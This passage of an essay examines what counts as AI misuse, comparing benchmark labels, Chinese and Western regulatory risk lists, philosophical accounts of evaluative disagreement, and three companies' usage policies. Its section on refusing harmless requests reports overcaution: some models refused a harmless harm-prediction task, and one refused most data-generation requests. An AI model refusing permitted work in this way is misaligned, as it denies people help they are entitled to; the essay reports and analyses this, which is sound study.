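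Even the annotators' majority vote differed from the label on about 17% of those answers, counting ties as mismatches. This is half the 34% rate at which DICES's crowd disagreed with its experts. The two studies used different material, and a language model produced the *BabelSafe* labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes. Still, people can disagree quite often about borderline cases even when nobody has asked for their values, so it would be wrong to attribute all of DICES's 34% to differences in moral outlook.

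### Where a benchmark gets its verdicts

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring models. To score refusals, its developers have to decide for each item whether a model *should* refuse.

Some researchers work from their own taxonomy. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task, scored against correct answers, that tests whether a model recognises when someone is misusing it. People in a pilot test got 100%, so the researchers dropped the task from their comparison of humans and models. Some cases are evidently undisputed, but a test made up of them can't show how a model handles contested uses. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) tries to allow for disagreement by separating a "baseline" layer, which includes encouraging suicide, from a "pluralistic" layer for religion, culture and politics, though someone still has to decide what goes in each layer.

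*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its categories of harmful use from government regulations and company policies, which differ among themselves. This approach doesn't require defending a theory of harm, and it allows the same model to be scored separately against each jurisdiction's rules. No model fully complied with either the American or the Chinese rules. Models refused relatively few requests in some categories that only the Chinese rules cover, such as adult content and defamation, which counts as a failure under the Chinese rules but not the American ones.

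When a benchmark takes its judgement of what is harmful from a government rule, that judgement also loses its basis if the rule is revoked. The American categories came from a 2023 executive order. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) records that another order revoked it in 2025. The revocation removed the rule behind the judgement but did not change how dangerous the test requests were.

The phone-agent study *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* relies on law most strictly. It defines a task as misuse if and only if the outcome of completing it would violate one of the regulations in its set. The study draws 144 real cases from six laws and administrative regulations and 34 official sources describing violations, and matches each case to the clause it broke. The laws appear to be Chinese, judging by the regulation on online abuse that the study names and by its 27 apps, which include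 Weibo, Douyin and WeChat.

This is misuse in the rule sense, which has the great advantage that anyone can check a verdict by looking up the clause, though the check shows only that the clause exists. Fraud makes up 11.5% of the 144 cases and "social polarization" 11.6%. The latter category includes promoting anti-marriage views, flaunting wealth and "lying flat", a Chinese expression for opting out of the pressure to compete. Elsewhere the taxonomy lists "politically sensitive prohibited speech". An agent therefore loses marks for helping its user post an essay against marriage, just as it would for helping with a scam. It would lose none for helping a state agency search through its citizens' data if the law permitted the search.

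### China's 31 risks and their counterparts

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has its own list of risks for chatbots and image generators. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) names 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power and harming the image of the state. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields like medical information.

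*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard based on this document, took effect in November 2025. It moves the same 31 risks to an appendix marked "for reference", but still requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of them. The benchmark CNSafe, described in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), also uses the list's five groups as its five dimensions.

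Democratic governments' rules are harder to compare with this, because they mostly regulate systems and practices rather than list forbidden content. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracted 23 risk categories from the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. Only seven of the AI Act's categories came with mandatory requirements, and the others appeared in explanatory passages. The table adds some rules from earlier sections.

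| Kind of use | China's 31 risks | EU and US documents |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Not named, though the list includes obscenity and anything else the law prohibits | An EU ban of July 2026 |
| Fraud | Not named, but illegal in China | A crime under general law |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not among the 31, but the 2024 document tells providers to watch for them | Within NIST's draft guidelines |
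| Adult pornography | On the list | Not a category in the US order of 2023 |
| Subverting the state or harming its image | On the list | Mainly a feature of Chinese rules |
| Discouraging people from voting | Not on the list | Closer to EU and US concerns |

The first three rows are common ground, although comparing only the headings wouldn't show this. China's list doesn't name fraud, for example, but the phone-agent study drew its fraud cases from Chinese rules and official reports. Drafters list what they think providers need to be told, and may leave out what every criminal code already covers.

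People can also use the same words and disagree about what they cover. Most governments oppose "extremism" and "false and harmful information", both of which are on China's list, but what these terms cover depends heavily on who decides what is extreme or false. An official who calls a protest leaflet extremist and a judge elsewhere who protects it may both say they oppose extremism.

The political rows differ in whom they protect. A rule against subversion protects the government from its citizens, while a rule against discouraging voters protects citizens' power to vote the government out. A campaign advert with invented scenes could break the first rule if it made the state look bad, or the second if it told people the wrong polling day.

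### Refusing harmless requests

If evaluators apply "harmful" too widely, models trained on their judgments will refuse requests they should fulfil. One prompt in *Paved with True Intents* is labelled "Completely Harmful", the top of the scale, though its stated purpose was only to get ways to insult someone, which novelists and comedians often need for their work.

In the *PluriHarms* study, Li and colleagues asked language models to predict how harmful people would find each request. Making that prediction doesn't help anyone carry out the request, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11% of the time and Claude Opus 4 refused 15%. The GPT models and several other Claude models never refused. The two models that refused seem to have reacted to the subject of the requests instead of the task. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures show that such refusals occur, but not how common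 they are now.

The phone-agent study is a less clear-cut case. It used the model DeepSeek V3.2 to fill in missing details of 100 violations for its test set, and 71 of the outputs were unusable because the model refused. The study was meant to make agents safer. But the details included such things as the private information to expose in a harassment case, and text like that would be just as useful to a harasser. Whether the refusals were mistakes depends on how much weight one gives to that risk.

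China's 2024 requirements limit both missed refusals and mistaken ones. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse. On another 300 that it should answer, it may refuse at most 5%, or 15 questions. Because harmless questions are far more common than harmful ones, a model could meet both limits and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose one question in a thousand is harmful and a model only just meets both limits. Out of a million questions, it would refuse 950 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real proportion is probably lower, since the test questions deal with sensitive subjects and most everyday questions don't.

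The questions a model must answer have to include some about China's political system, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without harming the image of the state. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that users can get the answers they were looking for.

### What disagreement is evidence of

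Studies like these can show whether evaluators share a standard, but not whether the standard is correct. If two doctors disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, one of them is wrong, and the number of doctors on each side is at best indirect evidence of which. The same is true of disputes about *p*. When people disagree about values, their disagreement doesn't establish the disfavour view without a further argument.

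Raters who have seen more abuse online find requests more harmful. The abuse may have made them oversensitive, or they may understand its effects better than other people do. The correlation fits both explanations, so knowing what kind of person gives a verdict doesn't settle whether the verdict is right.

In a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, majorities everywhere supported free speech in general. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports that support was lower and more divided for allowing statements that offend minorities or religion, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag. The countries looked much more alike on questions about AI. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, reports that less than half the public in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend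 religious beliefs or insult the flag.

Most Americans would let a person insult the flag, but the think tank's director told Latham that far fewer would allow it in AI-generated content. If misuse were whatever most people disfavour, a cartoonist in the United States would be misusing an image generator by making a picture of a burning flag that they could draw by hand without doing anything wrong. The respondents may have had in mind how easily people can flood the internet with such pictures using AI. That might be a good reason to treat the generator differently, but we can't tell from the percentages whether it is.

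## The argument that misuse is only disfavoured use

Suppose dissidents use a chatbot to translate witnesses' accounts of police beatings and to write leaflets calling for free elections. The country's information ministry says they are misusing AI, and an exiled lawyer says they are not. A sceptic might conclude that the ministry and the lawyer differ only in whether they like the leaflets, and that neither can be right or wrong about whether this is misuse.

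Disagreement alone doesn't establish this, so the sceptic needs an argument, which can run as follows:

1. A use is misuse only against some standard.
2. Which standard people apply depends on who is evaluating.
3. No standard is correct independently of evaluators.
4. So calling a use misuse means only that evaluators disfavour it.

### Breaking a rule and being disliked

It is hard to deny that misuse requires a standard. If someone reports that a colleague misused a chatbot, we can ask how, and any answer will mention something the use departed from, such as the chatbot's purpose, a rule, or what people owe one another. Gallie (1956) similarly says in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that to praise something is to assert that it meets standards people generally recognise.

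But failing to meet a standard is different from being disliked. A chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board breaks a rule even if everyone watching enjoys it. The same is true of usage policies. If a provider's policy forbids horoscopes, a customer who generates one breaks the policy even if everyone at the company now thinks the clause is silly and nobody minds the horoscope. Another customer, who generates insulting poems about the chief executive, may annoy the whole company without breaking any rule.

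The sceptic can reply that the clause would not exist if nobody had ever disliked horoscopes. That dislike may explain why the rule exists, but breaking the rule is still different from being disliked.

"Standard" is also ambiguous. People invent some standards, such as the rules of chess. Other standards are attempts to get something right, like a radiologist's criteria for a fracture. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, draws a similar contrast between legislators, who create laws, and scientists, who try to discover the laws of nature. The standard that misuse requires may be of either kind, so the first premise doesn't show that evaluators invent all standards of misuse.

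### The evaluator and the victim

Evaluators apply different standards, largely because they have different jobs. The ministry may judge the leaflets by a law against harming the state's image, the provider by its usage policy, and the exiled lawyer by whether they wrong anybody.

The claims of someone harmed, however, don't depend on who reviews the case. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a message that tricks a pensioner out of her savings, she has a complaint against him even if the provider's reviewer checks only for malware and passes the message.

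*Free Thinking for Expressivists* (Sinclair, 2008) distinguishes the claim that people's moral judgments depend on their attitudes from the claim that a judgment is equally good whatever attitude it rests on. Someone who came to approve of torture would start calling it right, but it doesn't follow that the new judgment would be as good as the old one, because torture would cause just as much pain as before. Similarly, replacing a strict reviewer with a lax one may change the verdict on a fraud without reducing the harm to its victims.

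The same leaflet may be legal in one country and illegal in another, but that is because its writers are subject to different laws, not because different people read it. The second premise is therefore true of the standards people apply, but it doesn't show which standard they ought to apply.

### Whether any standard is correct

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue*, a character raises the main worry behind that premise by asking who issues moral demands if no human being made them. Nature is indifferent to how people behave. If God issues the demands, people can still ask whether they are the right ones. Legislators write laws and drafters write usage policies, but the *correct* standard of misuse seems to have no author, and no instrument detects it.

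*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a thought experiment that the philosopher Sharon Street uses to support the premise. In it, another community's word "good" stands for a different property from ours. Street argues that "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" would then determine whose sense was better. If the ministry uses "misuse" for whatever weakens public order, and the exiles use it for whatever wrongs individuals, then on Street's view nothing outside the two groups' attitudes makes either usage the right one.

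Timothy Williamson replies that two such groups might both be stating truths that don't depend on anybody's attitudes. Britons and Americans, for example, mean different games by "football", and both can be right about who won. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether the provider should let the dissidents keep using the chatbot. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* also quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks that people making decisions must reason as if some properties had a "conclusive to-be-doneness". Two truths stated in different vocabularies wouldn't give the provider that conclusiveness.

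Realists hold that some moral standards are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. Enoch begins his case for this with a joke in which a child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke is funny because whether spinach is yucky for the child depends on his tastes. But it isn't funny when someone says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong.

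The joke works for some kinds of misuse and not others. A customer would sound as silly as the child if they said, "I'm glad I'm not with the provider that allows horoscopes, because I'd generate them, and they're against the policy." But it isn't silly to be glad that one didn't grow up among fraudsters, because one would have learned to think that emptying pensioners' accounts was fine.

Enoch grants that this shows only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. Many people's religious talk would pass the same test even if atheism were true. If moral talk does aspire to objectivity but there are no objective standards, then every charge of wrongful use is false, much as every claim about what Zeus wants is false. J. L. Mackie's "error theory" of ethics is a view of this kind. The sceptic's conclusion is different, because it makes the ministry's charge true as long as the ministry disfavours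 the leaflets.

Realists also have to explain why people disagree so much. Enoch suggests that people tend to accept moral views that suit them, which may be why the poor tend to believe in the welfare state and the rich in property rights. A ministry that might lose power because of the leaflets has an interest in condemning them. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2009), Enoch concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail, and that others challenge realism without refuting it. To make a stronger argument, an opponent would have to say which kinds of disagreement undermine objectivity and show that moral disagreement is one of them.

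Constructivists in ethics hold that moral standards come from evaluators, but not from whatever evaluators happen to dislike. On one familiar version, the correct rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for rules to live by together. A rule against defrauding pensioners easily passes this test, but a rule against publishing true accounts of police beatings probably doesn't, because the victims could reasonably reject it. So although the standard depends on evaluators, all actual evaluators could be wrong about it. The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable, since the ministry that bans accounts of police beatings will insist that no reasonable citizen could reject its rule.

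The correct standard could instead be the one that people would converge on if they kept improving their views. An official who thinks the leaflets are misuse, for example, might change his mind after meeting people the police had beaten. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines a hall of possible observers arranged by qualities such as knowledge and sensitivity. A person admires an observer further along, who admires another, and so on until the path reaches an observer who sees nothing left to improve. If everyone's path ended at the same observer, her judgments would give a standard that no actual ministry or company controlled.

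However, nothing guarantees that the paths would converge. Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants only to cause suffering and wouldn't accept any change that made him kinder as an improvement. Bex-Priestley thinks such a person is possible and would be wrong, so he doesn't rely on convergence.

None of these replies refutes the third premise, but a constructivist can accept a version of it and still think that every provider, court and ministry might be mistaken.

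### Expressing disapproval without "merely"

Expressivists are non-cognitivists who think moral words express attitudes, so they accept something like the third premise. But two of the best known, Blackburn and Gibbard, would not say that misuse is "merely" disfavoured use.

In Blackburn's dialogue, a realist accuses the expressivist of reducing morality to people "merely venting their own feelings". The expressivist answers that people can discuss moral choices as carefully as they discuss the choice of a school. When choosing a school, they weigh the advantages and disadvantages and hope to agree on that basis, rather than just shouting "Let's go here" or "Let's go there".

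A third character is a "quasi-realist", an expressivist who wants to keep ordinary moral talk, including talk of truth. The realist asks him who is to say which person in a moral disagreement is right, and he answers, "we are!" If one person thinks everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity and another denies it, the first thinks the second is wrong. A relativist who tells them that each has their own truth is avoiding the question of whether to give the money.

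On this view, when the exiled lawyer denies that the leaflets are misuse, she is refusing to condemn them, not reporting her feelings. She can give reasons, such as that the accounts are true and the public needs to hear them.

Sinclair imagines a word that does work as the sceptic's conclusion describes. His character Freddy uses "blad" for actions he disapproves of and thinks he is correct whenever he applies it. If Freddy says that kicking dogs is blad and someone asks why, he can answer only that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to share his disapproval. If he is fickle, his use of the word won't even help others predict what he will disapprove of next week. Sinclair argues that "blad" therefore can't help people coordinate their attitudes and actions, which is what expressivists think moral words are for.

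If "misuse" worked like "blad", the ministry could support its charge only by repeating that it disapproves. Actual ministries give reasons that other people can check, such as that leaflets will start riots. "Because our policy forbids it" can also be a useful answer, since a published rule lets customers know what to expect. Even a rule that depends entirely on the people who made it can be more stable than Freddy's moods.

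Expressivists can agree that fraud would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Sinclair treats this as a moral stance against letting people's approval settle whether something is wrong. Nick Zangwill objects that it can't be an optional moral opinion, because anyone who understands moral words knows that people can misapply them. Sinclair accepts that the possibility of misapplication is part of what moral words mean, and thinks expressivists can explain why, since moral words would be as useless as "blad" without it.

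So the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise. The sceptic would also have to show that a word expressing an attitude can only report that somebody has that attitude.

### Whether "misuse" is a thick word

The sceptic's conclusion also implies that calling something "misuse" gives no information about the use itself. This is false if "misuse" is a thick word, like "cruel" and "rude". Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether an act is cruel depends on what the act is like, and people often have a reason not to do it because it is cruel. In 1952, R. M. Hare had already distinguished "primarily" evaluative words, such as "good", from "secondarily" evaluative ones.

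Philosophers dispute whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. Those who think they can might analyse "selfish" as "bad in a certain way because of some instance of putting oneself first". John McDowell argues against such analyses by imagining an outsider to a community's moral outlook, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on thick concepts. Someone who can't even imaginatively share the sexual morality behind "lewd" probably couldn't predict what else the community would call lewd. If so, no neutral description covers the same things as "lewd".

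Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reply that the descriptive part can itself contain a value. On their analysis, a courageous person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The analysis separates description from evaluation, but an outsider still can't apply it without knowing which goals are good.

An outsider could often identify misuse in the purpose sense by reading the manual, and misuse in the rule sense by reading the policy, unless the policy uses words like "undue". To identify misuse in the harm sense, the outsider would need to know what the community counts as harm. This fits Elstein and Hurka's pattern, because "use meant to cause harm" contains a value embedded in "harm". So the harm sense is plausibly thick, while the other two are mostly descriptions that people can use to condemn.

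Ordinary speech supports this. The encyclopedia notes that it sounds contradictory to call something cruel "and not bad in any way for it". People can say that opening a paint tin with a screwdriver is misuse without condemning it, but it sounds very odd to say that someone misused a chatbot to ruin his neighbour and that there was nothing bad about it.

"Misuse" also differs from thick words that some people avoid because they reject the whole outlook behind them. People who object to the morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say even that someone *isn't* chaste. The exiled lawyer readily says that the leaflets aren't misuse, and she may call it misuse if the ministry uses AI to trace their authors. Both sides want to use the word, much as they both want to use "wrong".

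None of this proves that the evaluative part of "misuse" is objective. Someone could accept that the fraudster meant to take people's money and still treat the condemnation as an attitude. But then "misuse" would convey both the fact about the fraudster's intent and the attitude towards it, which is more than disfavour.

### Disputes with no agreed end

Gallie argues that some endless arguments about a word are perfectly rational, though a sceptic may suspect that they are really conflicts of taste. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and others in swerve or spin, and each team's supporters think it plays the game best. Everyone admits that the team with the largest and loudest following at any moment is the "effective" champion, but the other teams' supporters keep calling their own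 teams the true champions.

Gallie thinks that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work in a similar way and calls them essentially contested concepts. People use such a concept to credit someone with a complex achievement, whose parts they can rank in different orders. For example, people may take democracy to be mainly the majority's power to remove a government, equal access to political office, or continuous participation by citizens. What counts as the achievement can also change unpredictably, and each side knows that others contest its use of the word.

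He adds two conditions to distinguish these concepts from confused ones. All sides must accept the authority of a shared exemplar, as many political movements do when they claim inspiration from the French Revolution. Competition between the sides must also plausibly help to sustain or develop what was valuable in that exemplar.

"Misuse" fits only part of this account. People can weigh intention, damage, risk and rule-breaking differently, and new technology keeps producing uses that nobody foresaw. But the word names a failing rather than an achievement, and people don't treat clear cases of misuse, such as phishing, as traditions to uphold. "Responsible use" might fit better.

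"Misuse" may be a confused word by Gallie's conditions, and separating its senses may end some of the arguments. If the ministry means that the leaflets break the law and the lawyer means that they wrong nobody, both can be right. But if the ministry says that the leaflets harm the public, the two sides still disagree about harm and about what a government may demand of its citizens, and that dispute is close to Gallie's own examples.

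Gallie helps the sceptic by denying that any general principle can decide who uses an essentially contested concept best. But he also thinks an argument can have force for people it doesn't convert. Suppose the provider's staff learn that the accounts of beatings are accurate. A wavering employee may change sides, while a committed supporter of the ministry may only start to expect better arguments from the ministry, but both have responded to a reason. The lawyer can also admit, as the skittles supporters do, that the ministry's standard is the effective one without thinking it the right one.

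### Weeds, diseases and drugs

The disfavour view is roughly true of some words. A dandelion is a weed to someone who wants a neat lawn and a crop to someone who grows salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* explains that classes like "weed" and "vermin" exist because of human interests, even though scientists can study each of their members. If misuse were like this, a fraud that took a pensioner's savings would stop being misuse when the fraudster moved to a provider that didn't mind. It might stop being a breach of policy, but the pensioner would still have lost the money.

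"Disease" is a closer comparison. On the philosopher Christopher Boorse's naturalist account, a disease involves a bodily system failing to perform its natural function, and scientists can determine whether this is happening. Whether the failure is *bad* for the patient may be a further question that involves values. Normativists reply that values are involved from the start, because people first dislike a condition and then look for a bodily process to blame. *Health and Disease between Naturalism and Normativism* defends one of the intermediate positions, "subjectively salient naturalism".

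Until the 1970s, the dominant view in psychiatry was that homosexuality was a mental illness. Normativists say that activists changed this by moral argument, without any new scientific discovery. Naturalists say that the activists made psychiatrists see that they were breaking their own scientific principles. On either account the diagnosis was a mistake. If "disease" meant only a condition that doctors disfavoured, the diagnosis would have been correct until the profession changed its mind.

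The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a judgment that a condition is bad for society can pass for a judgment that it is bad for the patient. The ministry may be doing something similar if it says it is protecting citizens from harmful content when the leaflets threaten only the ministry.

The comparison with disease is imperfect. A chatbot has no natural function, only the purposes people give it, so departures from purpose are less objective than Boorse's malfunctions. But whether a fraudster meant to rob people is a matter of fact, and a diseased liver has no comparable intention. In *On the Distinction*, Boorse puts the use of health vocabulary for mental conditions "on probation" until there is a clear analysis of health in physical medicine. Similar caution would be sensible in applying the word "misuse" to contested uses.

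"Drug misuse" has the same three senses as misuse of AI. A patient who takes sleeping pills for a headache uses them for something other than their intended purpose. Someone who buys cannabis where it is illegal breaks a rule, though the same purchase may be legal elsewhere. Someone who puts sedatives in another person's drink intends harm. People would often also call it misuse when someone ruins his own health with a legal drug, without meaning to hurt anyone. A statistic on "drug misuse" therefore means little unless readers know which of these cases it includes.

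### Three tests for the ministry's charge

**Could every evaluator be wrong?** Suppose the ministry, the courts, the provider and most of the public all call the leaflets misuse. In the rule sense, they could all have misread the law. If they have read it correctly, they can't be wrong that the dissidents broke it, however bad the law is. In the purpose sense, they could all be wrong about which uses the provider had communicated. In the harm sense, they could all be wrong about what the dissidents intended. Realists and constructivists would add that the evaluators could also be wrong about whether losing an election counts as a harm.

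Expressivists can easily say that other people are wrong, but have more trouble saying that they themselves might be. According to Blackburn, a person who doubts her own opinion thinks that she might give it up if she became, for example, better informed or more imaginative. Andy Egan found a difficulty with this for *stable* opinions, which would survive every change that their holder would accept as an improvement. A person can think that somebody else's opinion is stable and false, as with the consistent Caligula, but she can't consistently think this of her own, because on Blackburn's account, suspecting that it is false means suspecting that some improvement would change her mind.

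Michael Ridge replies that anyone certain that her opinion is stable is already being smug. Bex-Priestley thinks the difficulty arises even without such certainty, and accepts that an expressivist must believe that any stable judgment of hers is true. This doesn't worry him, because she can't know in advance which of her judgments are stable and so can still doubt every one. An expressivist can therefore say that everyone who now condemns the leaflets is wrong, and that she may be wrong to defend them. The expressivist can't say that one of her stable judgments is false, but this gives the sceptic very little support.

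If the ministry meant only "we disfavour these leaflets" and the lawyer meant only "we don't", both would be telling the truth. They wouldn't be contradicting each other and would have nothing to argue about. Enoch suggests comparing how different arguments feel to the people having them. An argument about whether milk chocolate is better than dark feels like an exchange of preferences, whereas one about abortion feels more like an argument about what causes global warming. To the ministry and the lawyer, the argument about the leaflets probably feels like the one about abortion.

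How the argument feels to the two sides counts against the sceptic's account of what they mean, though it can't show that there is a fact to find. Disputes about misuse also differ from clashes of preference in how people ought to behave. If two friends want to see different films, taking turns is fair, but nobody thinks that a pensioner and a fraudster should split the pensioner's savings because their preferences conflict.

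Whether the ministry and the lawyer contradict each other depends on what each means by "misuse". If both mean use that the law forbids, they do, and a competent judge could settle the matter. If one means illegal use and the other means harmful use, they don't. If both mean harmful use, they contradict each other on the realist's view and have conflicting attitudes on the expressivist's, but on either view each must think the other is wrong.

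One way to test a verdict of misuse is to ask whether people would still reach it if their positions changed. Suppose the minister loses office, goes into exile and writes leaflets against his successor. If he would no longer call this misuse, though only his own position had changed, his original verdict probably depended on whose side he was on. The verdict on fraud depends much less on position. A provider's chief executive would still condemn the fraud if she had lost her own savings to it, and the fraudster would probably complain if somebody defrauded him.

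When people imagine trading places, they have to consider whether they would still think the verdict justified. A judge in a burglar's position wouldn't want to go to prison, but that doesn't make the sentence wrong. Sincere fanatics can also pass the test. A minister may sincerely believe that he would deserve prison for writing such leaflets, and still be wrong. So the test is better at exposing bias than at showing which verdict is correct.

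### How much of the sceptical view survives

In the purpose sense of misuse, the sceptic is right that the standard depends on people, because a society decides whose plan for a product counts. But that doesn't make misuse whatever people dislike. If the provider sells its chatbot for translating and writing, the dissidents are using it for its purpose, even though the ministry hates the result.

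More of the sceptical view holds when "misuse" means breaking a rule. Whoever controls the law can make a use count as misuse by forbidding it, and may forbid it only because they dislike it. If the ministry's law covers the leaflets, its charge of misuse is true, but the dissidents may have no reason to care beyond the risk of punishment. Even so, officials can be wrong about what their law forbids.

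In the harm sense, the sceptical conclusion holds only if a particular kind of relativism is true, on which "harmful" means harmful by the evaluator's own standard and that standard records only what the evaluator disfavours. Realists, constructivists and expressivists like Blackburn reject this relativism, while an error theorist would say that the ministry's charge is false, as is everyone else's. The sceptic is right that a verdict on a contested use may reveal as much about the evaluator's values as about the use. But to show that the dissidents are misusing the chatbot in this sense, the ministry would have to say whom they meant to hurt and how, and explain why losing power in a free election would be a harm.

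## How AI companies' usage policies treat contested uses

People who open an account with a chatbot company agree to a contract that includes the company's usage policy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include its usage policy and apply to anyone who uses the service. Breaking the policy is misuse in the rule sense.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes two ways providers make these policies binding. A provider that runs a model on its own computers usually includes the policy in its terms of service, and can limit or close the account of a customer who breaks it. A provider that lets people download the model can put the restrictions in a copyright licence instead. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure does not show how many people did harm, because the company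 also enforces other rules, such as limits on which countries it serves.

Developers publish a model card with a model to describe it and its intended uses, but the card is not an enforceable contract. In the card for MusicGen-Large, a music generator, Meta advised against making music that people would foreseeably find disturbing. A student who uses the model to score a horror film goes against Meta's stated purpose but doesn't break any binding rule.

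Rules on a model's own behaviour are separate from rules on what customers may do with it. Many developers train their models to be polite, for example, but don't forbid customers to generate rude replies. Developers also train models to refuse requests that would break the usage policy, so people can easily mistake a refusal for an accusation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, tells customers that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

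Governments mostly leave the content of these policies to the companies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies but not to enforce them, although a policy can be evidence of a system's intended purpose. China goes further and requires providers to act against illegal uses by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

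### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman read the policies of 30 providers as they stood in April 2024 and listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic named 69 of these uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies. Contested subjects appeared much less often, with political content in nine, weapons and surveillance in seven each, and plagiarism in four.

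These figures count explicit mentions, not everything the policies prohibited. Only 21 policies named child sexual abuse material or harm to children, but all 30 prohibited illegal content, so the other nine did not permit such material. Klyman suggests that disinformation ranked first because some providers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material, while a lot of disinformation is legal, so a provider that wants to stop it has to name it.

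Omissions from a policy are more informative when the use is legal. Nine startups restricted political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only four providers prohibited content that promotes eating disorders. In both cases, the other providers' policies mostly left users free to produce the content.

Klyman also measured the similarity of each pair of providers' policies as the share of the 127 categories that both included or both left out. Amazon's cloud service sold models from seven providers, including Anthropic, whose policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of categories. A customer of that service could therefore break the rules just by switching models. Providers with short lists score as similar because they leave out most of the same categories, so a high score doesn't show that two companies considered a use and reached the same view.

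### Rules that protect the provider

Klyman found that providers alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. Some of the rules protected the providers' own business. Sixteen of the 30 providers barred customers from using their models to build a competing service, and six more barred customers from training other models on the output.

Rules against using a chatbot's output to train competing models fit the disfavour view quite well. Suppose a company trains a translation model on a chatbot's output and sells it for less. The chatbot's provider loses customers, as a bakery does when a better one opens across the road. If the provider stopped minding, nobody would have a complaint. The company did agree to the terms, and breaking an agreement can wrong the other party, but the provider included that term because it didn't want the competition.

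OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, give a safety reason for a rule of this kind. The company says that training another model on its output can pass on capabilities without the safeguards that go with them. The concern is real, but the rule doesn't fit it very well. It applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, so it covers a rival with better safeguards and leaves out a dangerous model that doesn't compete. Still, the most capable copies would probably be competitors, so the safety reason may explain part of the rule.

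Some rules that protect a provider forbid acts that would be wrong whatever the provider thought of them. Anthropic's ban on paying with stolen cards is an example. Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. That rule protects a victim if models can suffer, but otherwise it needs some other justification, such as the effect on the person being cruel. The disfavour view may therefore be true of some clauses in a policy and false of others, so one has to assess each clause separately.

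### Five contested uses in late 2026

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) is much shorter than the other two. The three companies agree on clear cases such as fraud, which all of them prohibit, including sending fake bank messages, but they differ more on contested uses.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Bans campaign messages at scale, even truthful ones | Bans deception, fake sources and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive |
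| Sexual content about adults | Bans non-consensual content and sexual violence, with no general ban | Bans all explicit content | Bans pornography, with possible exceptions for art and education |
| Surveillance | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling; police and intelligence uses need approval | Bans tracking people without consent, including through old data | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
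| Security research | Bans breaching other people's systems and "unsolicited safety testing" | Allows it on one's own systems or with the owner's authorisation | Bans help with malware, with possible exceptions for science and education |
| Academic cheating | Bans "academic dishonesty" | Bans submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution | Bans claiming that a human alone made something, in order to deceive |

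AI companies' usage policies differ most on sexual content. A novelist who has Claude write an explicit love scene between two adults breaks Anthropic's policy, but using ChatGPT for the same scene wouldn't break OpenAI's. Google might make an exception for the scene as art. The novelist doesn't seem to harm anyone. Anthropic's policy reflects this by putting intimate images made without consent under cruel and abusive conduct, and explicit content in a separate section. A company can have decent reasons for not wanting to sell erotica even if the novelist did nothing wrong.

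A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, and also Google's if the student claims to have written it alone. Anthropic's rule applies the school's own standard, so it allows the same essay if the teacher permits chatbots.

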